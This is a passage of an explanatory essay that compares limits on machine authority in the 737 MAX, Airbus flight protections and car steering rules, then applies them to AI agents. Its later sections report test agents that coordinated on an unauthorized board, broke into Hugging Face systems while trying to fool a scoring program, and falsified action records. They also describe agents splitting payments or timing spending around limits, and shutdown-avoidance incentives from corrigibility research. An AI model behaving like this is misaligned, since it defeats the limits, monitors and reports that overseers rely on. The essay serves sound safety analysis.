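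The service record is too short to confirm that the design meets the standard to which the FAA certified it. In practice, "extremely improbable" means about one event in a billion flight hours, and showing that from experience alone would take about 3 billion hours without an accident. At two hours a flight, 7.3 million flights amount to about 15 million hours, or 1/200 of the required total, so regulators have to rely on analysis for failures this rare.

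The service record also doesn't isolate the effect of the new software from that of the other changes. Since 2020 every MAX pilot has known about MCAS and has practised with a false AOA reading in a simulator, and mechanics have checked the calibration of the vanes. These measures might have produced some of the improvement even with the old software.

The new logic is also really tested only when a vane gives a false reading. Before the grounding, two faulty sensors affected three flights, two of which crashed. At that rate, about 29 such faults would have occurred in 7.3 million flights. If none of the 29 led to an accident, the upper bound would be roughly one crash in ten faults, which is far better than two in three but much weaker assurance than the per-flight figure suggests. The estimate of 29 rests on only two faults, so the true number could be as low as four, and four faults without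 a crash would still be consistent with a crash in half of all cases. A published count of the flights on which the split-vane monitor shut MCAS off would reduce that uncertainty more than several million further flights with working sensors.

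## Airbus flight limits and car steering assistance

The redesigned MCAS is safe after a fault because the pilot can overpower it with the control column. In Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls, by contrast, computers limit how far the pilot can raise the nose, and pulling harder does not move the limit. International rules for steering assistance in cars are closer to the MAX redesign because they require that the driver always be able to overpower the system.

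### How Airbus limits the angle of attack

On a 737, the pilot's column moves the elevator through cables and hydraulics. The Airbus A320, the A330 and their sister models use fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's small sidestick sends an electrical signal to flight control computers that move the elevator. Under the usual control rules, known as normal law, the pilot uses the stick to command a manoeuvre and the computers calculate which surface movements will produce it.

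When the angle of attack (AOA) passes a threshold called alpha prot, the stick starts to command an AOA directly. If the pilot releases the stick, the computers return the aeroplane to alpha prot. If the pilot holds it fully back, the computers let the angle rise to a higher value, alpha max, which is still below the stall. The pilot can choose any angle between the two but nothing above alpha max. Both values fall as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed.

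The pilot cannot force the aircraft past alpha max without making the flight computers leave normal law. The computers do this by themselves when they lose too much valid data, and change to alternate law, which has no hard limit on angle of attack.

The Airbus limit protects against a pilot pulling back too far, perhaps because the ground is close or because nobody has noticed the speed falling. If the pilot could override the limit by pulling harder, it would fail when it was needed. MCAS only makes the column heavier near the stall, so a pilot who pulls hard enough can still stall a MAX.

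*Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the French bureau BEA, describes an ordinary example of this protection activating. An Air France A321 was approaching Paris in July 2012 when its speed fell without the crew noticing. The protection activated, and the incident caused no damage.

### Qantas Flight 72

The limit depends on accurate AOA data. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began to send false values. The other two worked normally throughout. The most detailed account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

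The A330's computers compared all three AOA values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed from the others, the computers used a remembered value instead of live data for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false spike but could fail when several spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, because a new one could arrive just as the computers went back to live data.

Two minutes after the unit failed, such a spike reached the control calculations. The computers commanded the nose down, and the aeroplane pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later they did so again, and the aeroplane pitched to 3.5 degrees below the horizon and lost about 400 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and the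 first movement threw almost everyone unrestrained against the ceiling.

The first command lasted less than two seconds. A pilot needs about a second just to recognize that something is wrong, so opposing it would not have prevented the injuries. The crew returned to 37,000 feet, diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first upset. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate. In two seconds MCAS moves the stabilizer by about half a degree, which leaves the pilot time to pull back. Limiting a machine's total authority therefore protects people only if the machine also acts slowly enough for them to respond.

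The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the software fault could have caused anything worse, so it rated the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The fault had affected an aeroplane's flight path once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The bureau found this acceptable, as the limit for a hazardous failure is one in ten million hours, almost three times the observed rate. But one event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate were 1.7 in ten million hours, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no more than one event in 28 million hours.

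Airbus gave crews a procedure for the failure, then redesigned the AOA calculation. The maker of the ADIRU agreed to improve the unit's self-test, which had not been designed to detect this kind of error. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had all missed the gap in the software during the original development in 1991 and 1992.

### Lufthansa Flight 1829

Many people who commented on the MAX redesign wanted a third source of AOA data. The A321 that flew as Lufthansa Flight 1829 on 5 November 2014 had three vanes, and two of them failed in the same way. As the aeroplane climbed out of Bilbao in the rain, bound for Munich, the first vane's reading stuck at 4.2 degrees, and about a minute later the second stuck at 4.6 degrees, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The two false readings agreed, so the computers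 rejected the third vane, which was correct. *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue*, a blog post by the security company Pen Test Partners, explains the voting this way.

A reading of 4 degrees is harmless at low speed. As the aeroplane climbed and its Mach number rose, alpha prot fell below the stuck readings, and the protection activated and commanded the nose down. Lowering the nose normally reduces the AOA reading, which ends the command. Here the reading could not change, so the command continued. The descent also raised the Mach number, which lowered the limits further.

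The table uses invented values for the two limits to show how the pilot loses control. The computers receive an angle of attack reading of 4.2 degrees throughout.

| Mach number | Alpha prot | Alpha max | Stick released | Stick fully back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.5 | 8.5 | Normal flight | The nose rises |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 6.0 | The nose drops, because 4.2 is above 4.0 | The nose rises, because 4.2 is below 6.0 |
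| 0.80 | 2.5 | 4.0 | The nose drops | The nose still drops, because 4.2 is above 4.0 |

In the case in the middle row, a pilot can stop the descent by holding the stick partly back, but in the last row no stick position will stop it. The pilots' forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot* reproduces a warning about this worst case, in which the nose-down command continues even with the stick fully back.

The captain noticed that the band marking the protection on his speed display was growing abnormally. The crew disconnected the autopilot and the aeroplane began to descend. They stopped the descent after about a minute, near 27,000 feet, having lost 4,000 feet, according to the interim report by the German accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015). Normal stick inputs could not end the protection, so the crew had to switch off two of the three air data references, the units that supply the computers with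 airspeed and AOA. This put the aeroplane into alternate law.

The crew was experienced. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* (2015) lists 12,414 hours on the type for the captain and 5,179 for the first officer, who was flying. They knew the aeroplane was doing the wrong thing, but they could not remove the cause with the stick alone. Switching a system off is slower than overpowering it, since pilots must first work out which system is at fault and which switch controls it. This crew had time to do so partly because the fault appears at high Mach numbers, when an airliner is usually far above the ground.

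The MAX's split-vane monitor would also have missed the fault, because the two readings differed by only 0.4 degrees. However, the pilot could have overpowered any MCAS command that followed.

Vanes had failed in matching ways before. Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, described how two vanes on an A320 froze during a test flight near Perpignan in November 2008, after water entered them when the aeroplane was rinsed three days earlier. Their readings stuck too low to trigger the protection. The crew, who expected it to work, slowed the aeroplane to test it, and the aeroplane stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven on board. Stuck vanes can therefore stop the protection from working as well as trigger it falsely.

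In December 2014 EASA issued an emergency directive on the Lufthansa fault. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) replaced it and dealt with the cause by requiring airlines to change the AOA sensors. It covered every A318, A319, A320 and A321 then certified. As after Qantas 72, the computers received more reliable information and continued to enforce the limit.

### US Airways Flight 1549

The best-known landing made with the protection active is also evidence of its drawbacks. On 15 January 2009 a US Airways A320 struck a flock of geese after taking off from New York and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The main account is the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

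Just before touchdown a pilot normally raises the nose to slow the descent, a movement called the flare. Sullenberger had no engine power and little speed to spare. The protection activated as he descended and let him keep pulling the stick back without stalling. Without it, he would have had to judge by feel how far he could pull, and a stall at that height would have dropped the aeroplane into the water.

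But the protection also stopped the captain from raising the nose as far as he asked. The FAA's accident summary, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, states that it inhibited the flare. The AOA rose from about 8 degrees to about 13 in the final descent. Another forum thread, *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, reproduces the technical explanation. While the protection is active, the control law includes a term that damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aeroplane repeatedly trades height for speed. Below 100 feet, this damping weakened the nose-up response even though the captain kept pulling the stick further back.

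The aeroplane hit the water at 125 knots, descending at 750 feet a minute, several times the rate of a normal landing. Its angle of attack was still below alpha max, so the damping probably made the impact harder than the limit alone would have. The damping is useful in ordinary flight, where an oscillation has time to develop, but it didn't help in the last seconds before the ditching.

The NTSB found that pilots would benefit from knowing that the computers may weaken their stick inputs while the protection is active, and it recommended that airlines flying Airbus aircraft teach this in ground school. A captain who knew about the damping might have held a little more speed for the flare, although he had only three and a half minutes between the bird strike and the landing in the river.

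An automatic limit that the pilot cannot override needs more reliable information than one the pilot can overpower, because the pilot cannot correct it when the information is wrong. The original MCAS had neither reliable information nor a design that ensured the pilot could overpower it.

### The 50-newton limit in UN Regulation 79

Many countries outside the United States approve cars under rules maintained by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) sets UNECE's rules for steering, and its introduction states that the driver can override steering assistance at all times by deliberate action. The regulation covers parking aids that work at up to 10 km/h, lane keeping, driver-commanded lane changes, and brief corrections against side winds or lane departure.

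An amendment published in November 2018 added emergency steering, which turns the car to avoid a collision. It limits the force needed to override the system to 50 newtons (UNECE, 2018), or about 11 pounds, which is close to the US limit for a long pull on an airliner's column. The 50-newton limit is public, unlike the pull that a MAX pilot might need at the maximum command limit. A later proposal let testers measure the override force with the car's own sensor or an external device such as a steering robot, according to *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

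The evidence for the 50-newton figure is thin. GlobalAutoRegs' *OICA-CLEPA bench study* summarizes a test by the trade associations of car makers and parts suppliers. All participants agreed that they could easily handle 50 newtons and that the figure suited every type of steering function. But a bench test like this measures the strength of people who know the wheel is about to push against them.

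Like the Airbus protection, emergency steering steps in when a human is making a mistake, but regulators let the driver overpower it. A weak system can still work because much of what it corrects is inaction. A driver drifting into another car's path is not resisting the wheel, so the system can steer the car back, whereas a pilot pulling towards a stall could overpower a weak system. Regulation 79 also covers a driver who starts to change into an occupied lane. The system must give way if that driver insists, so regulators accept some collisions to keep the driver in charge.

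The regulation also allows cars with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. In such a car, the driver's override passes through electronics, as an Airbus pilot's does, and works only if the electronics work. UNECE's working groups were still addressing this issue in May 2026, when a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs sought to clarify that steering must remain possible after a failure in the control transmission.

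### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot steering and controlling its speed. Where an exit lane splits from the highway, Autopilot steered the car into the gore area, the paved wedge between the diverging lanes. The car hit a crash attenuator, a barrier designed to absorb impacts, and the driver died.

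The UN rules do not apply in the United States, but the driver had the power they require because he could have turned the wheel or pressed the brake. *NTSB Reports Tesla Model X Accelerated Into Barrier in Fatal Crash*, an article based on the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported no braking or evasive steering, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel in the seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributed his lack of response to distraction and overreliance on Autopilot, and found that the car did not monitor driver engagement effectively.

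The MAX crews pulled back on the control column, but it was too weak to counter the nose-down trim from MCAS. In the Mountain View crash, the Tesla's controls were strong enough to override Autopilot, but the driver did not use them. A pilot flying by hand also feels the column grow heavy when MCAS acts, whereas Autopilot takes over the task that would otherwise keep a driver's hands and eyes busy. A driver is therefore least ready to override Autopilot when it has been working well.

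### Regulation 171 and the inattentive driver

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* came into force in September 2024 and covers systems that steer and control speed together for long periods while the driver remains responsible. Its introduction warns that the better such a system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it.

Like the older regulation, it requires that the driver be able to safely override or switch off the system at any time. It also requires that the system's actions, including those caused by a failure, stay controllable after allowing for the driver's reaction time. Manufacturers may do this by limiting the steering output, among other methods.

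The regulation's own numbers show why reaction time matters. For cars, the sideways acceleration at which the system keeps its lane may not exceed 3 m/s², and the acceleration may not build up faster than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. Suppose a fault on a straight road used all of that allowance. The acceleration would reach its maximum after 0.6 seconds, when the car had moved 0.18 metres sideways. After that, the distance in metres is

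*y* = 0.18 + 0.9(*t* − 0.6) + 1.5(*t* − 0.6)²

where *t* is the time in seconds since the fault began. After one second the car would be 0.78 metres off its path. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres on each side, so it would be about to cross the line just as an attentive driver began to respond. The two figures are ceilings for normal lane keeping, and the separate rule on controllability should force manufacturers to contain a fault more tightly than this.

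The system must also check that the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, it must bring the car to a stop. Unlike the override, which lets the driver take control from the system, this requirement makes the system act when the driver fails to supervise it. By May 2026 the regulation had two further series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and another proposal would revise how systems judge whether a driver is looking at the road.

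Regulation 171 states that current driver monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention. A driver who looks ahead with both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else would pass the check and still be slow to notice that the car is heading for a barrier.

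## Whether the principle carries over to AI agents

Rules for steering assistance work partly because a car's steering has one main effect, which engineers can measure in metres, whereas an AI agent can have many different effects. AI agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps, such as editing a company's code, paying its invoices or operating a computer as a human user would. A person typically sets the task and is supposed to step in if something goes wrong, roughly like a driver using Autopilot.

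### The principle and its conditions

The redesigned MCAS follows a rule that could apply to other machines. A machine's total effect on something should stay smaller than the opposite effect a person can exert without first switching the machine off. On the MAX, this rule protects people because five conditions hold.

| Condition | How the redesigned MAX meets it |
|---|---|
| The person and the machine act on the same quantity. | The elevator and the stabilizer both pitch the nose, so a pull on the column directly offsets MCAS. |
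| The limit is cumulative. | The maximum command limit counts the stabilizer's total movement from a stored position. |
| Something other than the limited function enforces the limit. | The cross-FCC trim monitor lets one computer block the other's faulty trim commands. |
| The person notices in time. | The nose drops and the column grows heavy, while a full command takes more than nine seconds. |
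| The person can undo the effect. | The thumb switches move the stabilizer back. |

The conditions depend on one another. If a fault does damage at a steady rate *r* and someone stops it after a time *t*, the total damage is

*D* = min(*C*, *r* × *t*)

where *C* is the cumulative limit. The original MCAS had no *C* short of the end of the stabilizer's travel, so the outcome depended on how quickly and fully the crew responded. A low enough *C* protects people even when *t* is long. If nobody can undo the damage, *C* has to be an amount that they can bear in full.

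### A payment limit with no total

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers' invoices of up to $100 each and sets no other limit. A database fault leaves a paid $100 invoice marked as unpaid, much as a broken vane keeps showing a high angle of attack. The agent pays the invoice again every ten minutes. After eight hours it has made 48 payments totaling $4,800, each within the limit.

A bookkeeper's correction could make things worse. If cancelling a payment marks the invoice as unpaid, the agent will pay it again after every cancellation. Similarly, the pilot's trim switch reset the original MCAS, which could then activate again.

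A daily limit of $500 per agent would stop this one after five payments. But companies can run many copies of an agent at once, and a fault in a shared database can mislead all of them. The table shows the most the agents could pay out in a day.

| Limits | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per payment | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| $100 per payment and $500 per agent | $500 | $500,000 |
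| The same, plus $5,000 for all agents together | $500 | $5,000 |

The company could instead try to get the same protection by limiting each agent separately. If it can afford to lose $5,000, it would have to restrict each of its 1,000 agents to $5 a day, and none of them could pay a $100 invoice. A shared total lets any agent make a normal payment as long as the group has not used up its allowance. But ten faulty agents could spend the entire $5,000 and leave the other 990 unable to pay anyone until the next day. Commenters on the MAX similarly worried that one false activation would leave MCAS unavailable when the aeroplane needed it.

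The payment service must also count correctly when requests arrive together. If 1,000 agents each request $100 at the same moment and the service checks every request against the same unspent total, it will approve all of them and pay out $100,000. The service must reserve each amount before it considers the next request. It must also keep the total itself, because an agent instructed to spend no more than $500 is enforcing its own limit.

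### Code, money and computer accounts

The principle applies well to money because money can be measured, and because the person and the agent act on the same account. The person can cancel a pending payment, ask for a refund or freeze the account, but once a fraudster has withdrawn the money, the company has probably lost it.

Code is easier to restore, though changes to it are harder to measure. Programmers keep their code in systems that record every change, so they can return to an earlier version in minutes. But the number of lines changed is a poor measure of an agent's authority, because one altered line can remove a password check, while a thousand reformatted lines may have no effect on what the program does. Restoring the old code also does not reverse what the new code did while it ran. If the new code deleted customers' records, the company needs a backup of those records too.

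The principle applies least well to an agent that operates a computer. Such an agent can send emails, delete files, change settings and share passwords, and their combined effect can't be measured with a single number. The MAX's limit can use a single number because MCAS affects pitch only by moving the stabilizer. A spending limit on a computer agent, for example, would not stop it from sending an email that gives away a trade secret.

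Engineers therefore usually limit such agents with permissions, which determine the files, accounts and networks an agent can reach. Permissions block certain actions entirely instead of keeping their effects small enough for a person to counter. This works unless an agent gets past the permissions, in which case the person has no equivalent of a control column to counter its actions and must find a way to shut it off.

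### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to measure how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

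OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them had set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

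Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks among the test's 898 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scoring program accept their answers, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores, because its scoring program did not contain the check they were trying to get around.

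The agents divided the work among themselves. One issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the group useful information. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

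A budget for each agent limits the group only if an agent's work ends when its budget runs out. In July, the results stayed on the message board, where other agents used them, and an agent that had almost reached its limit became more useful for risky experiments because it had less to lose. A limit for the whole group would have to cover computing time as well as money, and include agents that the company believes are working separately.

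The barriers around the agents were outside the models, so OpenAI had met the condition on enforcement at least in form. The agents got through by finding previously unknown weaknesses in shared systems. The cross-FCC monitor on the MAX has to catch a computer that fails at random, whereas a barrier around capable agents has to withstand a search for its weak points, which gets faster with every agent that shares its findings.

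In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their actions, which investigators rely on. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program, not people. But human supervisors read the same transcripts, so falsifying them weakens oversight whatever the purpose.

Some agents declined to take part after reading the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period quickly joined the attack, so individual restraint did little to limit the group.

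OpenAI's later tests suggest that agents in ordinary products might not behave the same way. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Both findings come from the company itself, after the event, but they suggest that a large part of the failure was a decision to run capable agents without existing protections.

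### How long it took OpenAI to notice

In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, along with other cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation after the agents' activity caused an outage. The people running the investigation did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's own alert came only on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

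Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The signs reached people, as the stick shaker and the nose-down trim reached the MAX crews, but in both cases those people did not recognize what the signs meant soon enough.

People could not have followed the agents' messages directly. The agents sent 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, or about 125 hours. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read them. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, describes this problem in industrial plants where computers do the routine control and a human operator watches for faults.

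In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest, and loses skill from lack of practice. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. The operator also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer was installed because it decides faster and better.

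The argument fits AI agents closely. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a post on a software blog, applies it to its main example, office work that agents do while a human monitors them. The fit is imperfect because a person supervising an agent can often examine its work afterwards. A programmer can spend hours reviewing a finished change to the code before it goes into use, whereas Bainbridge's operators had to respond while the process was running.

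*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the habit in Bainbridge's field of treating the variability of human behaviour as a defect to remove. Few of the field's usual solutions would work if people could not adapt. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, for example, the crew survived because the captain tried something the checklist had not clearly called for. But people can adapt only when they have time and can perceive the fault, and neither was true of OpenAI's staff during most of the July agents' activity.

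Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, however much it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built. She also recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap.

That last recommendation suits most AI agents better than an aeroplane. A pilot cannot stop an aeroplane in the air, which is why the MAX needs a person who can counter MCAS while it runs. A company can usually stop a coding agent or a payment agent, though some work will be left unfinished. Stopping is harder for agents that run something people depend on from minute to minute, such as a hospital's booking system.

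OpenAI has moved towards its eventual goal of fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Its monitors, programs that search a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, now send alerts straight to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Thirty minutes is quick for a human investigation, but a group of agents can do a lot in that time. If a company's agents together paid out $100 every second, they would spend $180,000 in half an hour. The shared limit of $5,000 would stop them after 50 seconds, before anyone had read the alert.

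OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, and the next one may look different.

### When a system can plan around its limit

MCAS contains no description of the limit on its commands, and it cannot choose commands to stay just under that limit. An AI agent can read its spending limit in the company's policy, or work it out from a refused payment, and take it into account when planning.

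An agent could get around its limits without being hostile to the company. If it has a limit of $100 per payment and is told to buy a $250 piece of software, it might split the purchase into payments of $100, $100 and $50. If it also has a daily limit of $500 that resets at midnight, it can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. The MAX's limit also resets during a flight, but MCAS cannot deliberately wait for the reset. An agent could also give its supervisor a persuasive case for a higher limit, and the supervisor might not be able to tell whether the case was sound.

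Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the extreme version of the problem. They call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or helps its creators' attempts to correct it or switch it off. It also does not deceive them, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and passes these properties on to any systems it creates. The difficulty arises only once a system can consider options such as disabling the switch or manipulating the people who might use it.

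Their central example is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent chooses whatever action has the highest expected score, and its designers have to decide how many points it gets for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 points, that shutting down on command is worth *c*, and that the programmers have a 50 percent chance of pressing the button. By misleading them, at a cost of 1 point if it finishes the task, the agent can reduce that chance to 10 percent. Its expected scores are

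honest: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*

misleading: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

Misleading the programmers gives the higher score whenever *c* is below 7.75. Raising *c* creates the opposite problem. When *c* is above 10.25, the agent will give up 1 point if doing so raises the chance of a shutdown to 90 percent. It might then behave alarmingly to get someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist for any actions of the two kinds.

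Setting *c* to 10 removes both incentives, because the agent then expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. But an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair it. Soares and colleagues list five requirements for a good solution. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it, build only other agents that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They knew of no solution that met all five. Nayebi (2026) still uses the list as the definition of corrigibility.

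The requirement about other agents applies to spending limits. If an agent can start copies of itself, each with a fresh allowance, its own limit does little to restrict total spending, so the copies have to draw on the same allowance as the agent that started them.

Soares and colleagues also think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a more intelligent system may find a way round restrictions that looked solid to its designers. They would rather build one that never has an incentive to resist. On this view, limiting a system's authority is a poor substitute for building one that cooperates.

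Their agents are mathematical idealisations that maximise a fixed score, and today's language models are not clearly like that. The July agents show that the concern is more than theoretical, since they put great effort into getting around restrictions to pass a test, and they did not need a goal of resisting OpenAI to do so. But nobody yet knows how to build and verify a system without such incentives, so refusing to use limits until someone does would leave people with less protection.

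### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

Suppose a purchasing agent thinks that a deal has a 70 percent chance of gaining its owner $100 and a 30 percent chance of losing $100. If the agent buys at once, the expected gain is $70 − $30 = $40. If it asks first and the owner always decides correctly, the deal goes through only if it is good, so the expected gain is $70. Asking is worth $30 because the owner's answer gives the agent information it lacks.

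Now suppose that the owner decides wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the deal is good or bad. The expected gain from asking is then

0.7 × 100 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 100 × *e* = 70 − 100*e*

This is more than $40 only if *e* is below 0.3. If the agent is 99 percent sure the deal is good, asking is worthwhile only if the owner is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. In this simple version, the agent gains by deferring only when the owner errs less often than the agent expects to err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human more realistically, as most likely to make mistakes when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the agent's uncertainty and the human's reliability.

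Deferring to a human is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. Airbus limits angle of attack for a similar reason, to protect the aeroplane from a pilot's mistakes.

Later work disputes how the model represents the situation, but does not remove its dependence on the machine's doubt. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, arguing that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises both the original analysis and a later reformulation, and proposes a model in which the human signals preferences to the machine, which then chooses the action that best serves those preferences.

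Deference that depends on the machine's own uncertainty can fail after a fault. The original MCAS acted on one false sensor reading that its software treated as valid, and it did not compare that reading with a second one. A machine in that position has no reason to wait for a human, even if its designers built it to defer whenever it is unsure. An outside limit on what the machine can do still works when the machine is confidently wrong, but it works less well if the machine plans around it. The machine's willingness to defer matters more in that case, so a company that uses agents needs both safeguards.

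### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended up to 27 July 2026). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect unexpected behaviour, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

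Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers people's ability to notice, counter and undo what an AI system does. It sets no limit on the cumulative effect of the system's actions and does not require anything outside the system to enforce one, although it says that oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy. A payment agent with a stop button and no daily spending limit could provide the listed abilities and still spend a great deal before anyone pressed the button. UN Regulation 79 is more exact, since a tester can check whether a driver needs more than 50 newtons to override the steering.

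Much depends on what "effectively" means, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system well enough. Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this requirement does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The Mountain View driver got reminders from his car to keep his hands on the wheel, but they did not keep him attentive.

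The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The stated reasons were that technical standards and the national bodies that would assess compliance were late, and that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. In general, a high-risk system on the market before those dates comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so an agent that writes code for a company's website would usually fall outside Article 14.

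### EASA's proposals on AI in aviation

EASA, which reviewed the MAX redesign for Europe, is also writing rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal prepares the industry for two levels of AI: systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

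According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposed requirements include transparency and human oversight and do not depend on the technology. The proposal concerns AI, however, whereas MCAS, which caused both accidents, was a short set of fixed rules. Regulators dealt with it under the ordinary safety rules for aircraft systems. A learned system controlling the stabilizer would need to meet the same standard for its worst output, but it would be harder to show that the analysis had covered every way of reaching that output.

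A limit like the MAX's would help with that difficulty. If simple software outside the learned system restricts its total effect on the stabilizer, engineers can test that restriction thoroughly without predicting everything the system might do. This is the best argument for bringing the principle from aviation to AI. The people who check the system have much less to understand, because they need to know the limit and what lies beyond it, not the system's reasoning.

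### What limits cost

Limits make agents less useful. An agent with a $5,000 total cannot pay a $20,000 supplier, and one that must wait for approval before each change to a program loses much of its speed advantage. Boeing faced the same trade-off, because MCAS had to move the stabilizer far enough to make the column feel heavy. It could keep that movement within what a pilot could counteract with the column because MCAS needed only a fairly small amount. For some tasks, an agent will need more authority than any person can counteract in order to be useful.

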